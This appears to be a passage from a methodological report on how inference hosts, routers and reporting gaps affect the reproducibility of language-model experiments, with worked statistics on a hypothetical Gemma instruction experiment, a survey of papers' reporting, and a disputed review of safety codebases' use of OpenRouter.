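Software such as Inspect makes it easy to switch hosts, but switching may change more than the host. For example, Inspect can send the same Claude task to Anthropic's API or to Amazon Bedrock. UK AISI notes that for tasks that involve operating a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 gets a newer set of tools on Anthropic's API and an older tool on Bedrock. A difference in results between the two hosts could therefore come from the tools.

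Suppose that the Gemma experiment gives these deletion rates on two hosts:

| | Old instruction | New instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Host B | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| Average | 8% | 12.5% | +4.5 points |

The average of 4.5 points describes neither host. It hides an interaction, which means that the effect of the instruction depends on the host:

interaction = (20 − 12) − (5 − 4) = 7 points

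The researcher needs a confidence interval for the interaction to judge whether it is real. The table assumes that the runs are independent and that each of the four cells has the same number of runs.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval, 200 runs per cell | 95% interval, 500 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on host A | 8 | 0.9 to 15.1 | 3.5 to 12.5 |
| Effect on host B | 1 | −3.1 to 5.1 | −1.6 to 3.6 |
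| Average effect | 4.5 | 0.4 to 8.6 | 1.9 to 7.1 |
| Interaction | 7 | −1.2 to 15.2 | 1.8 to 12.2 |

With 200 runs per cell, the effect is statistically significant on A and not on B, but chance could explain the difference between the hosts because the interval for the interaction includes zero. With 500 runs per cell, the interval excludes zero.

Even then, the interaction is clear only in percentage points. The new instruction multiplied the odds of deletion by 1.83 on A and 1.26 on B, but with 500 runs per cell, chance could easily explain the gap. The instruction might multiply the odds equally on both hosts and add fewer percentage points on B because deletion is rarer there.

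With the larger sample, the researcher may claim that the instruction increased deletions on host A during the period she tested. She may add that she found no clear effect on host B, where an increase of more than about 4 points is unlikely. The average applies only to a user who sends half of the requests to each host. If A handled 90% of the requests, the expected increase would be 7.3 points, and if it handled 10%, the increase would be 1.7 points. Two hosts are too few to predict the effect on a third.

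She should not yet claim anything about Gemma's weights. Under the old instruction, host A's deletion rate was already 8 points higher than host B's, as large as the treatment's biggest effect. At least one of the hosts may have a fault, and a run on rented GPUs with the official template would help find it. If the rates there are close to 4% and 5%, the finding is probably about host A's service. If they are close to 12% and 20%, host B may be changing the prompt, perhaps by dropping the instruction.

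### What researchers report now

Many papers don't contain enough information for this kind of investigation. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers that five leading machine learning and language processing conferences accepted from 2023 to 2025. They used a language model to find the papers whose experiments ran open-weight text models locally. It selected 9,018, and the team checked a random sample of its decisions by hand.

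| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to code | 2,257 |
| A link to something other than a GitHub repository | 663 |
| A GitHub repository that is deleted, empty or has no code | 460 |
| Code without a file listing the software it needs | 1,778 |
| Code with such a file | 3,860 |

Of the 2,257 papers with no code, 820 (36%) named the inference engine, as did 180 (39%) of the 460 with an unusable repository. Both groups most often named Hugging Face's transformers library.

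The paper's abstract says researchers rarely report the inference stack, a somewhat stronger claim than these figures support. The survey doesn't give the share of papers with working code that also name the engine in their text. However, a file that lists the required software may leave out version numbers, so the 3,860 papers in the last row aren't necessarily reproducible.

Pape and colleagues recommend reporting different details for each kind of access.

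| Access | What to report |
|---|---|
| Own or rented hardware | Engine and version; exact model file and precision; hardware; decoding settings; handling of the prompt and chat template; relevant optimizations; if possible, a container or a list of exact software versions |
| Managed service | Provider; exact model ID; date of the experiment; all API settings; any model revision or system fingerprint that the service returns |
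| Router | Router and API version; routing policy; host and model for each request, where available; whether retries or fallbacks were on; exact requests and relevant response metadata |

A system fingerprint is a code that changes when the provider changes its set-up. Researchers should report the routing policy with a date, because routers such as OpenRouter change their defaults. If a researcher can't fix either the host or the model's revision, Pape and colleagues advise describing the results as time-dependent.

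They also ask researchers to publish a score for every question, so that others can run paired tests, and to report variation between repeated runs separately from variation between engines. Running one engine twelve times doesn't show how another engine would score. Higton and colleagues add that researchers should publish the raw responses.

The checklist doesn't mention tool-call parsers or content filters, which can matter just as much. A report on the Gemma experiment could cover most of these points in a few lines:

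> We ran Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter on the `deepinfra/fp8` endpoint from 5 to 7 October 2026. We turned fallbacks off and did not allow unsupported settings. The temperature was 1, top-p was 0.95, and the output limit was 8,000 tokens. We ran the old and new instructions 500 times each, in random order. We retried failed runs up to three times on the same endpoint; six still failed and are listed separately. Content filters blocked no runs. Full requests, responses and metadata are in the repository.

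### A disputed review of safety code

In July 2026, a participant in an AI safety fellowship posted a review of how research code uses OpenRouter. The participant claimed that 31 of 32 influential codebases, all except nostalgebraist's, used OpenRouter unsafely, meaning that their results could have come from an unsuitable or changing host.

Claude produced this count by examining 35 repositories that mentioned OpenRouter, of which 34 called it and 32 used it for published results. The reviewer checked some of the individual cases but not the totals.

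Another safety researcher agreed that people should fix the host but objected strongly to the evidence. Claude had counted MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as AI safety research. In a second audit, it had marked Anthropic down for not guaranteeing in writing that a model's weights stay fixed, although Anthropic's documentation does so. The researcher thought numbers like these should not appear among a post's main claims. The reviewer then moved the count to a footnote, described it as Claude's and corrected the statement about Anthropic, and the researcher withdrew a vote against the post.

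The count is therefore poor evidence of how common the problem is in safety research. Even a correct count of projects that left the host unspecified would not show how many reached a wrong conclusion as a result. A large effect could remain after a change of host, and a project that studies what ordinary OpenRouter customers receive may have a good reason to use default routing.

The review is more convincing about researchers' lack of awareness. The reviewer reported that about half of the safety researchers they had asked didn't know that hosts could differ in this way. The sample was informal, but the critic, who had assumed that everyone already kept the host fixed, was also surprised by how many did not.

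The reviewer's advice, which doesn't depend on the disputed count, was to keep the host fixed, record it for every request and correct shared evaluation libraries to support both. Changes to shared libraries could help most, because one correction reaches every project that uses the library. The reviewer also proposed a new organisation that would run models for researchers in the same way every time. This would spare each team from maintaining its own servers, but a mistake in the shared set-up would affect many papers.

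### Is a fixed host enough?

According to the review, fixing the host is the best practice available to people who use third-party services, but only hardware under the researcher's control is safe. The critic had regarded fixing the host as the ordinary precaution and offered 100-to-1 odds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock would not degrade or replace a model, apart from unexpected faults. When others reported that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently on different routes, the critic explained that the bet was about deliberate, unannounced changes.

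Whether a provider meant to change the stack makes little difference to an experimenter. Anthropic accidentally sent Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in 2025, and anyone who tested the model that August may have measured the fault. Pinning the host also can't remove the variation that Higton and colleagues found between repeated requests to the same host.

Controlled hardware can remove run-to-run variation, at least at temperature zero, but the repeatable results can still be wrong. The developer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM controlled the whole stack and still lost most of the valid tool calls at first. With controlled hardware, though, a researcher can find such a fault, correct it and publish the exact configuration so that others can check her work.

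A fixed host is enough for many comparisons between two prompts if the researcher interleaves runs of the two prompts, finds a large effect and limits her claim to that endpoint. She needs controlled hardware if her claim is about an open-weight model's weights, if the effect is only a few points, or if the result depends on individual answers that others must be able to reproduce.

Nobody outside the developer and its partners can run a closed model on controlled hardware. The best substitute is to repeat the comparison on a second route, such as Bedrock, and again on the first route some weeks later. If the effect appears each time, a temporary fault or one company's servers are unlikely to be the cause, though a fault in something both routes share could still be.
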